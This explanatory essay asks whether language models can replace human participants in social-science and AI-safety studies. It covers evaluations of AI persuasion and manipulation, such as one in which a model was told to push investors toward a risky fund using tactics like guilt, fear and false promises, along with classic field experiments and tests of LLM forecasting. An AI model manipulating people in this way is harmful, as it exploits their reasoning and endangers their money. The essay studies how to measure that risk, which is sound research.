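# Can language models replace human participants in studies of AI persuasion and misuse?

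## Simulated participants and what it would take for them to replace people

A simulated participant is a large language model (an AI system trained on text to generate text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) that a researcher has prompted to answer or act as a person in a study would. Social scientists use simulated participants to try out surveys and experiments. AI developers use them to test whether a new system can persuade or manipulate people, by having the system talk to a second model that plays the person. What developers can learn about real people from such a test depends on how closely the simulated participant resembles a real one, and in which respects.

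Before releasing a new model, a developer may want to know whether it can talk people into risky choices with their money. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested this for Gemini 3 Pro with recruited participants, who believed they were testing an investment platform. In the American version, each participant divided a hypothetical $1,000 between a stable fund and a riskier fund with higher possible returns, discussed the choice with the model for at least five exchanges, and then divided the money again. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for one of the funds and, in one version of the test, to use manipulative tactics. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model. At the end, participants could stake part of a bonus payment on the allocation they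 had chosen.

The developer could more cheaply prompt another model to play the investor. The prompt gives an age, an income, a temperament and a starting allocation. The two models exchange messages, and the simulated investor then gives a new allocation. This saves the developer the cost of recruiting people if simulated investors move toward the risky fund about as much as people do. Otherwise, the developer has only measured how one language model responds to another.

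### How a researcher builds a simulated participant

Simulating participants requires a persona, the text of the study, a question and repeated runs. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, developed this method for GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, and named it silicon sampling. For each person in an existing American survey, they wrote a first-person backstory with short sentences on ideology, party, race, gender, income and age. The text ended just as the speaker was about to list four words that describe supporters of one party, and GPT-3 filled in the words. The model picks each next word partly by chance, so repeated runs on the same backstory can give a range of answers, as a group of similar people would.

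The backstories also do statistical work. Let V be an answer, such as a vote, and B a backstory. A model trained on internet text has absorbed its own mix of backstories, in which some groups appear far too often. Argyle and colleagues replaced that mix with the backstories of a nationally representative survey, so that the estimate for the population becomes

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B in the survey), summed over all backstories B.

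The survey supplies the second factor, but only the model supplies the first, which is the probability that a person with this background gives this answer. The whole method depends on that probability.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of persona now in use. One is a list of traits. The other, the "digital twin", is a real person's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts, which the model uses to predict that person's response to something new. To simulate an experiment, the researcher adds the description of one experimental condition to the prompt, collects the answers, repeats this with the other condition and compares the two sets. The same persona can go through each condition with no memory of the other, which no human participant can do.

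*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) focuses on four of the choices researchers make when they simulate participants: which model to use, how high to set its temperature (how much chance enters the output) or reasoning effort, how much demographic detail to give, and how to present the questionnaire's scales. Researchers who recruit people also make design choices, but they have no setting that changes how much the participants vary.

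### Experiments, effects and units

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a questionnaire. In January 2019, Pew Research Center asked half of its respondents about the availability of jobs in their area and the other half about "good" jobs. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from the research network EGAP, explains that random assignment lets researchers treat a difference between the groups' answers as an effect of the wording. The outcome is a belief, attitude or intention that respondents report.

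A field experiment takes random assignment into a real setting and usually records what people do. A charity might add a sentence about a matching gift to half of its appeal letters and then count the donations. The economist John List calls this a natural field experiment when people go about their day unaware that they are in a study. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) names three features that can separate other experiments from ordinary life: people choose whether to enrol, the researcher has built the environment, and participants who know they are being watched care more about what the observer thinks. *Field experiments* (Harrison and List, 2004) gives a more detailed list of six factors, including the stakes, the goods on offer and the information people bring with them.

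The investment study is closer to the laboratory than to the field on List's three features. People signed up for it, both funds were invented, and everyone knew they were testing something. Even a simulated investor that matched these participants perfectly would only match how people behave in a study, and people with savings at risk might behave differently.

The treatment effect is the difference in average outcome that an intervention causes, compared with a control group. Suppose participants who talk to the model put 58 percent of their money in the risky fund, while the control group puts in 50 percent. The treatment effect is 8 percentage points. To compare this with effects on other outcomes, such as petition signatures or supplement purchases, researchers divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much individuals normally differ on it. If allocations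 have an SD of 20 points, the effect is 8 / 20 = 0.4 SD. For a yes-or-no outcome, the SD is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who say yes. If 20 percent of people would donate without the intervention, the SD is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so a rise of 4 percentage points is an effect of 0.04 / 0.4 = 0.1 SD. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) converts results from many economic trials this way, preferably using an SD measured before the treatment began.

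Standardized effect sizes can mislead in a simulated study because they divide the average shift by the standard deviation (SD). If simulated investors vary half as much as people do, with an SD of 10 points instead of 20, the same 8-point shift comes out as 0.8 SD instead of 0.4, and the effect looks twice as large.

### Forecasting a study is a different task from playing in it

Vivalt uses language models differently. The model receives the plan economists registered before running a trial, along with a question that specifies the intervention, outcome, sample and unit. It returns a predicted average effect and an uncertainty range. The process involves no personas or individual answers. This is a model forecast, a single estimate for a whole comparison, and the model can base it on whatever its training text contained about similar trials. If the training text included the results of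 that same trial, which is called contamination, the model may recall the answer instead of predicting it.

A simulated participant produces one person's response, so a researcher has to subtract one group's average response from the other's to get a treatment effect. Some researchers predict the results of experiments this way. The accuracy of those predictions is evidence about simulated participants because the predictions are calculated from their responses. Vivalt's forecasts are at most indirect evidence about simulated participants.

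A model can be able to describe a distribution of human choices but unable to sample from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests the two abilities separately in models trained to follow instructions. If 70 percent of people would choose A and 30 percent B, a model describes the distribution by stating the right percentages once. To sample from it, the model must choose A in roughly 140 of 200 separate calls, with no information in any call about the others.

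A third task is to play a simulated target, a simulated participant whom another AI system tries to persuade or manipulate in conversation. The model has to stay in character over many turns. Both models read the earlier replies before writing new ones, so an unrealistic concession in the second turn affects the rest of the conversation. A model might answer a questionnaire like a cautious retired teacher, yet give in sooner than such a teacher would in an argument. It might also never get bored or suspect a sales pitch. Good survey answers and forecasts can't rule out these problems.

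### Persuasion and manipulation

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to influence someone's opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication that appeals to the person's decision-making. This definition covers both honest argument, or rational persuasion, and manipulation, which covertly bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. For example, a model that shows an investor two funds' past returns and argues for the risky one is using rational persuasion, but it is manipulating if it invents a deadline so that the investor has no time to think.

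Many cases fall between honest persuasion and deception. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) gives the example of a persuader who selects only the facts that suit their case. Every statement may be true, but the listener still gets a distorted picture. The paper also notes that researchers disagree about whether a language model can have intentions, which makes any definition based on intention hard to apply. Tests avoid this problem by giving the model a goal in its instructions and observing what it writes.

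Whether manipulation must be covert is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises the objection that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people still call them manipulation. In practice, researchers count overt tactics too. The eight manipulative tactics that Akbulut and colleagues count in a model's messages include appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and pressure to conform, as well as stealthier ones such as false promises.

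A model's propensity is how often it manipulates, measured by counting the tactics it uses. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change as a result. Change in belief is usually measured as the belief shift, the difference between a person's ratings of a statement or option before and after the conversation. Because a belief shift alone does not show whether honest argument or manipulation caused it, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". Measuring efficacy requires someone whose mind can change, so a simulated target replaces the thing being measured. Propensity can be measured from the persuading model's messages, but those messages depend on what the other side writes, so a simulated participant that writes oddly may draw out odd tactics.

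### Why researchers simulate people

The most obvious reasons to simulate participants are money and time. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) note in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* that field experiments are expensive and slow. Online studies cost less, but testing even one model can take many of them. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people to test one model on three topics in three countries. A developer may have several candidate versions of a model, and each change in training or instructions could alter how the model persuades. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine automated tests on each of fifteen models, or 135 combinations. Few budgets would cover that many tests with human participants, which helps explain why some developers already use simulated targets in their own evaluations.

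Hullman and colleagues collect further arguments for simulation from the literature. Simulated respondents do not tire of long questionnaires, and they might represent elites or small minorities whom researchers struggle to recruit. Researchers can also use a simulated run to find confusing instructions before any person sees them. The simulation does not need to be very accurate for this last use, since a human study follows.

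Using simulated participants also avoids harming real people. Researchers may not let a model talk people out of their savings or off their medication to find out whether it can. Akbulut and colleagues state that inducing real harm in an experiment is not defensible, so they used fictitious funds and health supplements and told participants so afterwards. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* mentions the same advantage for tests of social media platforms that would be impractical or unethical with real users.

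The ethical argument is a strong reason to want simulated participants, but it doesn't show that their responses can be trusted. When researchers can't ethically run a human study, they have no human results to check the simulated ones against. They can compare simulated and real people on mild harms and then extrapolate to severe ones, but methodologists still debate whether such a check can ever justify the extrapolation. A study with recruited people also has to extrapolate, from an invented supplement to a real drug, but it at least starts with a human reaction.

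### Six standards for standing in

A simulation standing in for people can mean that it gets any of six things right. From the weakest standard to the strongest, these are the direction of an effect, the order of interventions, the size of effects, the spread across people, the course of a conversation, and the ranking of AI systems by danger. The standards are ordered by how much a decision can rely on each, and meeting a stronger one doesn't always mean meeting the weaker ones. For example, a simulation that gets exact sizes right also gets directions right, but one that gets every size wrong by the same factor can still rank AI systems correctly.

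A hypothetical example shows how the weaker standards differ. Suppose a developer compares three ways of arguing for the risky fund. Among people, a table of past returns raises the allocation by 10 points, a story about a neighbour who grew rich raises it by 4, and a warning about missing out lowers it by 2. A simulation that returns +12, +15 and −1 gets the direction of all three effects right, so it would help the developer decide to discard the warning. But direction is an easy standard to meet, because researchers mostly test things they expect to work, so always guessing "positive" would often be right.

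The same simulation has the order wrong, and a developer who relied on it would study the neighbour story as the strongest tactic. Suppose instead that the simulated effects were +25, +10 and −5, which puts them in the right order but makes each one two and a half times too large. The correlation between simulated and human effects, the most common summary in this literature, would be perfect, because multiplying every effect by 2.5 leaves a correlation unchanged. The error in size matters when a decision depends on a threshold. If the developer's rule is to hold back any model that shifts allocations by more than 5 points, the neighbour story would exceed that limit in the simulation, with an effect of 10 points, although it moves real people by only 4.

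Simulated answers can match the human average and still miss the harm. A 10-point average shift could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that nine people in ten ignored the model and the tenth moved everything from the stable fund to the risky one. Those are very different findings about safety. To meet the standard of spread, simulated answers must vary as much as human answers do and in the same pattern, including differences between groups such as the old and the young. Researchers test this by comparing whole distributions of responses, not just averages.

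Simulated targets should be judged by how their conversations unfold, a standard that a model's forecast cannot meet because it contains no conversation. Two investors may finish with the same allocation even though one demanded evidence at every turn and the other agreed politely at once. Because the persuading system adapts to those replies, the developer needs simulated targets to object, evade, change the subject and walk away about as often as people do, and at about the same points in the conversation.

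A release decision requires ranking AI systems by danger, and a regulator comparing companies would want the same kind of ranking. If simulated targets are twice as gullible as people toward every system, the ranking stays the same. But an error that varies from system to system can reverse it. For example, if simulated targets are persuaded by long, orderly arguments and people are persuaded by warmth, a system that writes long, orderly arguments will look more dangerous than a warm one, and the warm one will pass. Agreement between several simulated tests would not show that the ranking is correct, as Dementaviciute and colleagues point out, because tests can agree without measuring persuasion. Checking the ranking requires data from people who talked to the same systems.

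## Field experiments on norms, ethnicity and ethical choices

Researchers can test whether simulated participants behave like people by comparing their choices with the results of field experiments on hiring, social norms and honesty. This is a demanding test because several of the best-known results contradicted what a well-informed person would have guessed. Most of the experiments also recorded real decisions by people who did not know they were being studied.

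### Names on résumés

Economists had long disagreed about whether American employers treat equally qualified Black and White applicants differently. Some expected a good test to expose prejudice, while others thought that the pursuit of profit and affirmative action had ended unequal treatment or even reversed it. In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this by answering more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with close to 5,000 invented résumés (*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, 2004).

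Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. The researchers randomly gave one résumé of each quality a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a name like Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They picked the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each one suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are common among African-Americans but which many people did not identify as African-American. The researchers then counted the voicemail messages from employers who wanted an interview.

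Applications with White names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, or about one in ten, compared with 6.45 percent, or about one in fifteen, for those with African-American names. A White name raised the callback rate by about as much as eight additional years of work experience. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the education of mothers who chose it, which is some evidence against the possibility that employers were reacting to the social class they inferred from a name.

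The results for stronger résumés are harder to anticipate, because the racial gap grew when credentials improved. Employers called White applicants with stronger résumés 27 percent more often than those with weaker ones. For African-American names the improvement was only 8 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. If employers doubt the skills of Black applicants, better credentials should reassure them and shrink the gap. One explanation Bertrand and Mullainathan consider is that some employers stop reading when they see the name, so they never see the credentials further down the page. They conclude that existing economic models of discrimination explain the full set of results poorly.

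Sending four résumés per advertisement is enough to measure an average gap, but it reveals little about any one employer. Employers called no applicants for 83 percent of the advertisements. Of the 220 employers who called anyone, 111 called more applicants with White names, 46 called more with African-American names and 63 called equal numbers of each. Some of the 157 unequal results are due to chance, because an employer who wants to interview only one of the four applicants will appear to favour one group even if race played no part in the choice.

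Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, got around this problem by applying to the same companies repeatedly. They chose 108 of the largest American employers and sampled up to 125 entry-level jobs at each, every one in a different county. They sent each job four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively White name on the other. Employers responded to 24 percent of the more than 83,000 applications within 30 days. Black names lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points.

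Kline and colleagues found that racial discrimination differed widely between large companies. Readers of the earlier study would probably have guessed that these companies all discriminated to a similar degree, because Bertrand and Mullainathan found much the same gap across industries and employer sizes. The standard deviation of the racial gap across companies in the newer study was 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. The most discriminatory fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the responses that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating and expected no more than about one of those identifications to be wrong.

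Although strong bias was concentrated in some firms, most of the others seem to have had a mild bias, and the data are consistent with all 108 firms favouring White names at least slightly. It would also have been hard to guess where the bias was strongest. Racial gaps varied little from state to state, but industry explained about half of the variation between firms. The gaps were larger in sectors where employees deal with customers, and much smaller at firms that contacted applicants from a central office.

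### Small averages and uneven outcomes

Kline and colleagues also varied the apparent sex of the applicants. On average, men and women were equally likely to hear back, and a smaller study would have reported no effect. But the gap between men and women varied more across companies than the racial gap did, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some firms, such as clothing stores, preferred women, while others, such as wholesalers of durable goods, leaned toward men. These preferences cancelled out in the average, but individual applicants still lost opportunities because of them.

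An average effect near zero can come from an intervention that does nothing or from one that has strong effects in both directions. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with the distribution of effects across individuals and deriving the average from it, since a modest average can also come from a large effect on a few people.

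The shape of an outcome's distribution doesn't determine how large an intervention's effect is or how much it varies between people. Responses to job applications are very skewed, since most applications get none, whatever name is on them. Donations are often skewed too, and sometimes have two peaks, one at zero and another at a round sum. In such cases the average may describe hardly anyone. A researcher can see the shape of the outcome by plotting each group's results. The distribution of effects is harder to estimate, because an ordinary experiment never observes the same person both with and without the intervention. Kline and colleagues could estimate it for companies only because they tested each company many times.

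Skewed outcomes also complicate the use of SD units. The 3.2-point gap in Boston and Chicago is between 0.11 and 0.13 SD, depending on which group is the baseline. The 2.1-point gap at large employers is about 0.05 SD. Many social scientists would call both effects small, even though the first means that a Black applicant has to send 50% more applications than a white applicant to get the same number of callbacks.

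### What people believe about their neighbours

Telling people how their behaviour compares with their neighbours' is a cheap way to try to change it. *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007) tested this on electricity use in 290 households in San Marcos, California. The researchers left notes on front doors giving the household's own consumption and the neighbourhood average. It would be reasonable to expect the comparison to shame heavy users into cutting back and have no effect on frugal households.

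Heavy users cut back by a little over a kilowatt-hour a day, but households that had been using less than average raised their consumption by almost as much. They had learned from the note that they were making more effort than their neighbours, and they moved toward the average. Other households got the same information with a hand-drawn face, smiling if they used less than average and frowning if they used more. In this group, low users kept their consumption low. The two cues conflict for low users, because the average shows that others use more electricity while the smiling face shows that others approve of using less.

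The company Opower later mailed similar comparisons to American homes. *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (Allcott, 2011) analysed randomised trials of these reports covering 600,000 households. The reports offered no money but reduced electricity use by 2 percent on average, about as much as a short-run price rise of 11 to 20 percent would. The heaviest tenth of users cut their consumption by 6.3 percent and the lightest tenth by 0.3 percent, so the earlier increase among low users did not reappear.

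It is still uncertain why the comparison did not backfire in Opower's larger programme. Opower's reports also praised households that used little, so Allcott compared households just above and just below the cut-off for a more favourable rating. They had almost the same consumption but received different praise, and this difference had no significant effect on their later use. The California result is evidence that a comparison can backfire, but I would be wary of assuming that either result would hold in the other setting.

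The effect of a norm also depends on what people already believe about it. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports an experiment on this with 500 young married men in Riyadh. Few Saudi women worked, and husbands typically had the final word on whether their wives took a job. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Most of them underestimated how many others in the room agreed, so accurate information about the other men's opinions would show them more support than they expected.

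The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the informed men, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives. They were also more likely to have interviewed for one. Any increase in the number who held such a job was too small to distinguish from chance.

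The correction worked because the men had underestimated other men's support. Where men already guess correctly, the same announcement should change little, and where they overestimate support, learning the truth could discourage them. To predict the result, a forecaster would have to know the private opinions of young men in Riyadh and what those men believed about one another's opinions.

### Fines and lost wallets

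Standard economics predicts that people do less of something when it starts to cost them money. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested this in *A Fine Is a Price* at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived late to collect their children. After four weeks of observation, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (then a little under $3) for parents who came at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

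Lateness rose at the centres with the fine and eventually settled at about twice its earlier level. When the centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, parents kept arriving late. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine made the extra time seem like a service they could buy. Or they may have worried about what the centre would do to latecomers, and learned from the small fine that the worst consequence was mild. A much larger fine might well have worked, but the experiment tested only one amount.

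*Civic Honesty Around the Globe* by Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) also reports an unexpected effect of money, which made people more likely to try to return a lost wallet. Research assistants handed more than 17,000 wallets to employees at banks, hotels, post offices and other public places in 40 countries, said they had found them in the street, and left. Each wallet was transparent and held business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of about $13, while others held no money. Employees contacted the owner about 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with it, and the rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries.

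In a few countries, the researchers added wallets with about $94. Members of the public expected honesty to fall as the sum increased. Economists expected it to make almost no difference, as Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, show by setting their forecasts beside the outcome:

| Money in the wallet | Economists' forecast | Actual return rate |
|---|---|---|
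| None | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists predicted the return rate for the fullest wallet exactly, but they overestimated the rate for the empty one. As a result, they forecast that the rate would fall by 3 points from the empty wallet to the fullest, whereas it rose by 27 points in the experiment.

Cohn and colleagues attribute the rise in return rates partly to people not wanting to see themselves as thieves. Ignoring an empty wallet is a small lapse, but keeping one with $94 in it feels like theft. Concern for the owner also played a part. Wallets with a key, which is valuable to the owner but worthless to a finder, were returned more often than wallets without one. Some people may still have been tempted to keep the money, but on average these other motives were stronger.

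### Testing many interventions at once

It is hard to tell from these experiments which approach works best, because one counted callbacks, another kilowatt-hours and another wallets. A megastudy solves this by testing many interventions at once, in one large sample and on one outcome. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes an example with Walmart's pharmacies in autumn 2020. The organisers invited about 100 behavioural scientists to propose text messages encouraging people to get a flu shot. They then randomly assigned nearly 700,000 patients to receive one of 22 messages or no message.

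All 22 messages did better than no message. The most effective one told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you", and two further studies confirmed that similar wording helped. A megastudy like this is a good test of the ability to rank interventions correctly, because it tests every message on the same population with the same measure of success. It also reports failures along with successes. But the organisers chose among the proposals partly by their forecast impact, so even this list left out ideas that looked weak from the start.

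The winning intervention's estimated effect needs a downward correction. If 22 messages all raised vaccination by exactly 2 percentage points, random variation would still make some look better than others, and the best might appear to raise it by 3. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and Duckworth and Milkman recommend shrinking the top estimate for this reason. Without that correction, a forecaster who correctly predicted 2 points would seem too pessimistic.

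Megastudies are expensive, and they are better suited to testing text messages and small rewards than laws or taxes. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 54 programmes for encouraging about 61,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

### How well people predict social science

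These failures are famous partly because they are surprising, so they make human forecasters look worse than they are. A fairer sample comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post studies and collect forecasts before the results are known. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which attracted 53,298 forecasts. In the 66 projects with available results, forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was quite predictive of the actual effect.

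Academics were more accurate than other forecasters, but expertise in the field of the study did not help. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. In posts about the paper, Vivalt (2025) attributed this to a set of overconfident forecasters, whom the platform could track across studies. The platform also identified some people who did consistently well.

Averaging experts' forecasts makes them much more accurate. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict the results of 15 treatments in one experiment. The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, and 96 percent of the experts did worse individually. Otis found a similar pattern in *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*, which used forecasts from 863 academics. A single expert correctly predicted which of two policies would have the larger effect 65 percent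 of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The average forecast of 30 experts was right 86 percent of the time.

*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) reports that, across five studies, 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often did worse. This can be consistent with the more favourable findings from other studies, because experts can rank interventions correctly while overestimating their effects. For example, if three interventions have true effects of 4, 2.5 and 1 points and an expert predicts 10, 7 and 4, the predictions correlate perfectly with the true effects but are wrong by 4.5 points on average. Predicting zero every time gives an average error of only 2.5 points, but doesn't help anyone choose between the interventions.

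Halving the expert's forecasts would cut the average error to 1 point without changing their order. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend this kind of correction, and also recommend giving more weight to people who have been accurate before. Forecasters do not seem to make this correction themselves. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, participants who learned that a pilot of the intervention had found no effect remained as optimistic as the others.

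Even predictions based on real results from earlier studies carry considerable uncertainty. For each of 47 combinations of a development programme and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, Vivalt predicted the result of one study from the results of the others. The median error was 0.093 SD and the average error 0.170, so a minority of predictions missed by a lot. The median error is nearly twice the racial gap that Kline and colleagues measured at large employers. A forecaster who predicted no discrimination there would have been off by only about 0.05 SD, so on subjects like these, a forecast can have a low average error and still miss the effect entirely.

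## Language models tested on 276 economics field experiments

Predicting whether an intervention will raise or lower an outcome is easier than predicting by how much. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested language models on the easier task, asking them to forecast the results of 276 field experiments from leading economics journals. The best model picked the right conclusion 78 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. These results are now dated, since the newest model tested was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Vivalt has since asked newer models to predict the size of effects as well as their direction.

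### From journal articles to multiple-choice questions

Chen and colleagues started with 6,544 papers that contained keywords related to field experiments and were published in four top economics journals between 2000 and 2024. They used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to classify each paper from its title and abstract, then to reclassify those that passed, this time from the full text.

For each remaining paper, Claude filled in a form with the experiment's goal, treatments, outcomes, participants, duration and workflow, followed by its main conclusions. In a separate session, Claude split the conclusions into single statements. It then wrote two false versions of each statement, one that reversed its direction and one that denied any relationship. For example, if the true conclusion was that housing vouchers reduce employment, one false version was that vouchers increase employment and the other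 was that the two are unrelated.

The forecasts came from OpenAI's GPT models. Each model received the description without the conclusions, along with the true statement and the two false ones in shuffled order, and had to choose one. Because answers vary from run to run, the researchers asked every question 20 times and recorded the share of right answers as the accuracy for that conclusion.

An earlier version of the paper covered 1,638 conclusions that Claude had extracted from 319 experiments. When the researchers checked these by hand, they found that 377, nearly a quarter, were incomprehensible or did not appear in the original papers, which shows the risk of automating this kind of test without reading the results. Removing them left 1,261 conclusions from 276 papers. The researchers also took the numbers out of 86 conclusions, so that "a 30 percent rise in income" became "a rise in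 income". The test therefore covers only the direction of effects, which is the weakest standard for a simulation that stands in for people.

### Accuracy by model and prompt

The models answered under two prompts. The basic prompt asked for an immediate choice. The other used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps, and required the model to name the elements that should decide the question before choosing.

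| Model | Basic prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 78% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that newer models do better but that the gains are shrinking. The gains did shrink with the chain-of-thought prompt, from 8 points to 2, but they grew with the basic prompt, from 5 points to 9. Three models are too few to establish a trend.

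### The same mistakes, twenty times over

GPT-4o was 78 percent accurate overall, but its chance of being right varied widely from one conclusion to another. It was right in at least nine attempts out of ten on about 71 percent of the conclusions, and in at most one out of ten on about 18 percent. About a tenth of the conclusions fell in between.

The two peaks are in the model's accuracy, not in the participants' behaviour. Chen and colleagues call the performance "highly skewed", which could be taken to mean that models fail when human outcomes such as donations are skewed, but they did not test that.

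The two peaks matter because they show what kind of error the model makes. Suppose that every attempt were an independent draw with a 78 percent chance of success. Then only 15 percent of conclusions would reach 18 or more right answers out of 20, and practically none would fall to 2 or fewer. A majority vote over the 20 attempts would remove almost all the errors, because the probability of 10 or fewer right answers is

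P(X ≤ 10) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.78^k × 0.22^(20 − k), summed from k = 0 to 10, ≈ 0.005.

The vote would fail on about seven of the 1,261 conclusions, counting ties as failures. With GPT-4o's real pattern of errors, it would fail on all of the roughly 227 conclusions (18 percent) that the model nearly always got wrong, so voting could not raise accuracy above 82 percent, however often the researchers asked.

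Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy barely changed whether they asked each question 10, 20 or 30 times. This isn't evidence of reliability, because the average would stay about the same whether the errors were independent or systematic.

A researcher also can't spot the bad forecasts by looking for signs of uncertainty. If GPT-4o settled on a single answer for each conclusion in both peaks, then 80 percent of those consistent answers were right (71 of every 89), hardly better than its accuracy overall. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *EconCausal*, found a related kind of overconfidence with a larger set of questions drawn from economics and finance papers. When they withheld the setting of a study and added "unknown" to the possible answers, GPT-4o chose "unknown" for only 7 percent of the economics questions.

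The same arithmetic applies to simulated participants. Averaging a thousand runs of one model removes most of the random variation in its answers, but not a tendency that all the runs share.

### Do ethnicity, norms and ethics explain the errors?

If the errors are systematic, it would be useful to know in advance which experiments they will affect. Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the topic of each experiment, and in the earlier version of their paper they attributed the errors to three topics: gender differences, ethnicity and social norms.

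The percentages in that version give the claim little support. GPT-4o was right on 76 percent of all conclusions. It scored 94 percent on positive conclusions about ethnicity and 80 percent on negative ones, both above average. It scored 78 percent on socioeconomic status, another supposed weakness, and 74 percent on social norms, two points below average. On gender, it scored 87 percent for conclusions that favoured women and 74 percent for those that favoured men.

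The later version uses a regression, which estimates how accuracy varies with several characteristics at once. For each conclusion, Claude divided 100 percent among seven topics: gender, ethnicity, social norms, ethical dilemmas, age, socioeconomic status and everything else. It also labelled the conclusion's "sentiment" as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). In simplified form, the regression is

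accuracy = a + b × topic + c × sentiment + d × (topic × sentiment),

with a separate b and d for each topic. A negative b would mean that the model does worse on that topic in general. A negative d, the interaction term, would mean that the topic lowers accuracy on positive conclusions and raises it on negative ones.

No topic had a statistically significant effect on its own. Some interactions between topic and sentiment did, but the social-norms interaction was significant only for GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models. R², the share of the variation in accuracy explained by the regression, ranged from 0.017 to 0.079. For GPT-4o with the chain-of-thought prompt, the regression as a whole was not significant (p = 0.319). If topic and sentiment were unrelated to accuracy, a fit at least this good would occur about a third of the time.

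A low R² alone does not rule out a large difference between topics, because accuracy is nearly all or nothing and even a large difference would explain little of its variation. If a model were right on 88 percent of one half of the conclusions and 68 percent of the other, R² would be only about 0.06. The overall test for GPT-4o is better evidence, because the topics were supposed to explain that model's two-peaked accuracy. The regression gives no good reason to think that they do.

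The paper's discussion of ethical dilemmas also seems to reverse the estimated pattern. The interaction with sentiment is negative, so under the reported coding, an ethical dilemma makes positive conclusions harder to predict and negative ones easier. The discussion would fit this estimate only if the researchers coded sentiment differently from the way they report.

It is also unclear what "positive" means, because Claude was instructed only to say whether the conclusion was positive, negative or neutral. In one experiment, for example, fines made parents in Haifa collect their children late more often. That result is positive if "positive" means an increase, but negative if it means a welcome outcome. A model labelling more than a thousand conclusions could easily switch between the two meanings.

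The topic labels are rough as well. The instructions discouraged Claude from giving any topic 0 percent, so an experiment on gym attendance might get a small share for ethnicity. The seven shares always add up to 100 percent, so one topic can rise only if another falls, and each estimate is meaningful only relative to the other topics. The researchers also lost 306 conclusions to content filtering. Such filters react to text they classify as hateful, sexual or violent, so the missing conclusions are unlikely to be a random sample, and experiments on ethnicity or gender may be over-represented among them.

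The evidence that errors depend on subject matter is stronger for political ideology. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models could predict the direction of 1,056 published effects on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would disagree, such as the effect of a minimum wage on hiring. On average, the models were right 70 percent of the time when the published result matched the interventionist expectation and 60 percent of the time when it matched the market expectation. The gap appeared in 17 of the 20 models and hardly shrank when the researchers compared questions of similar difficulty.

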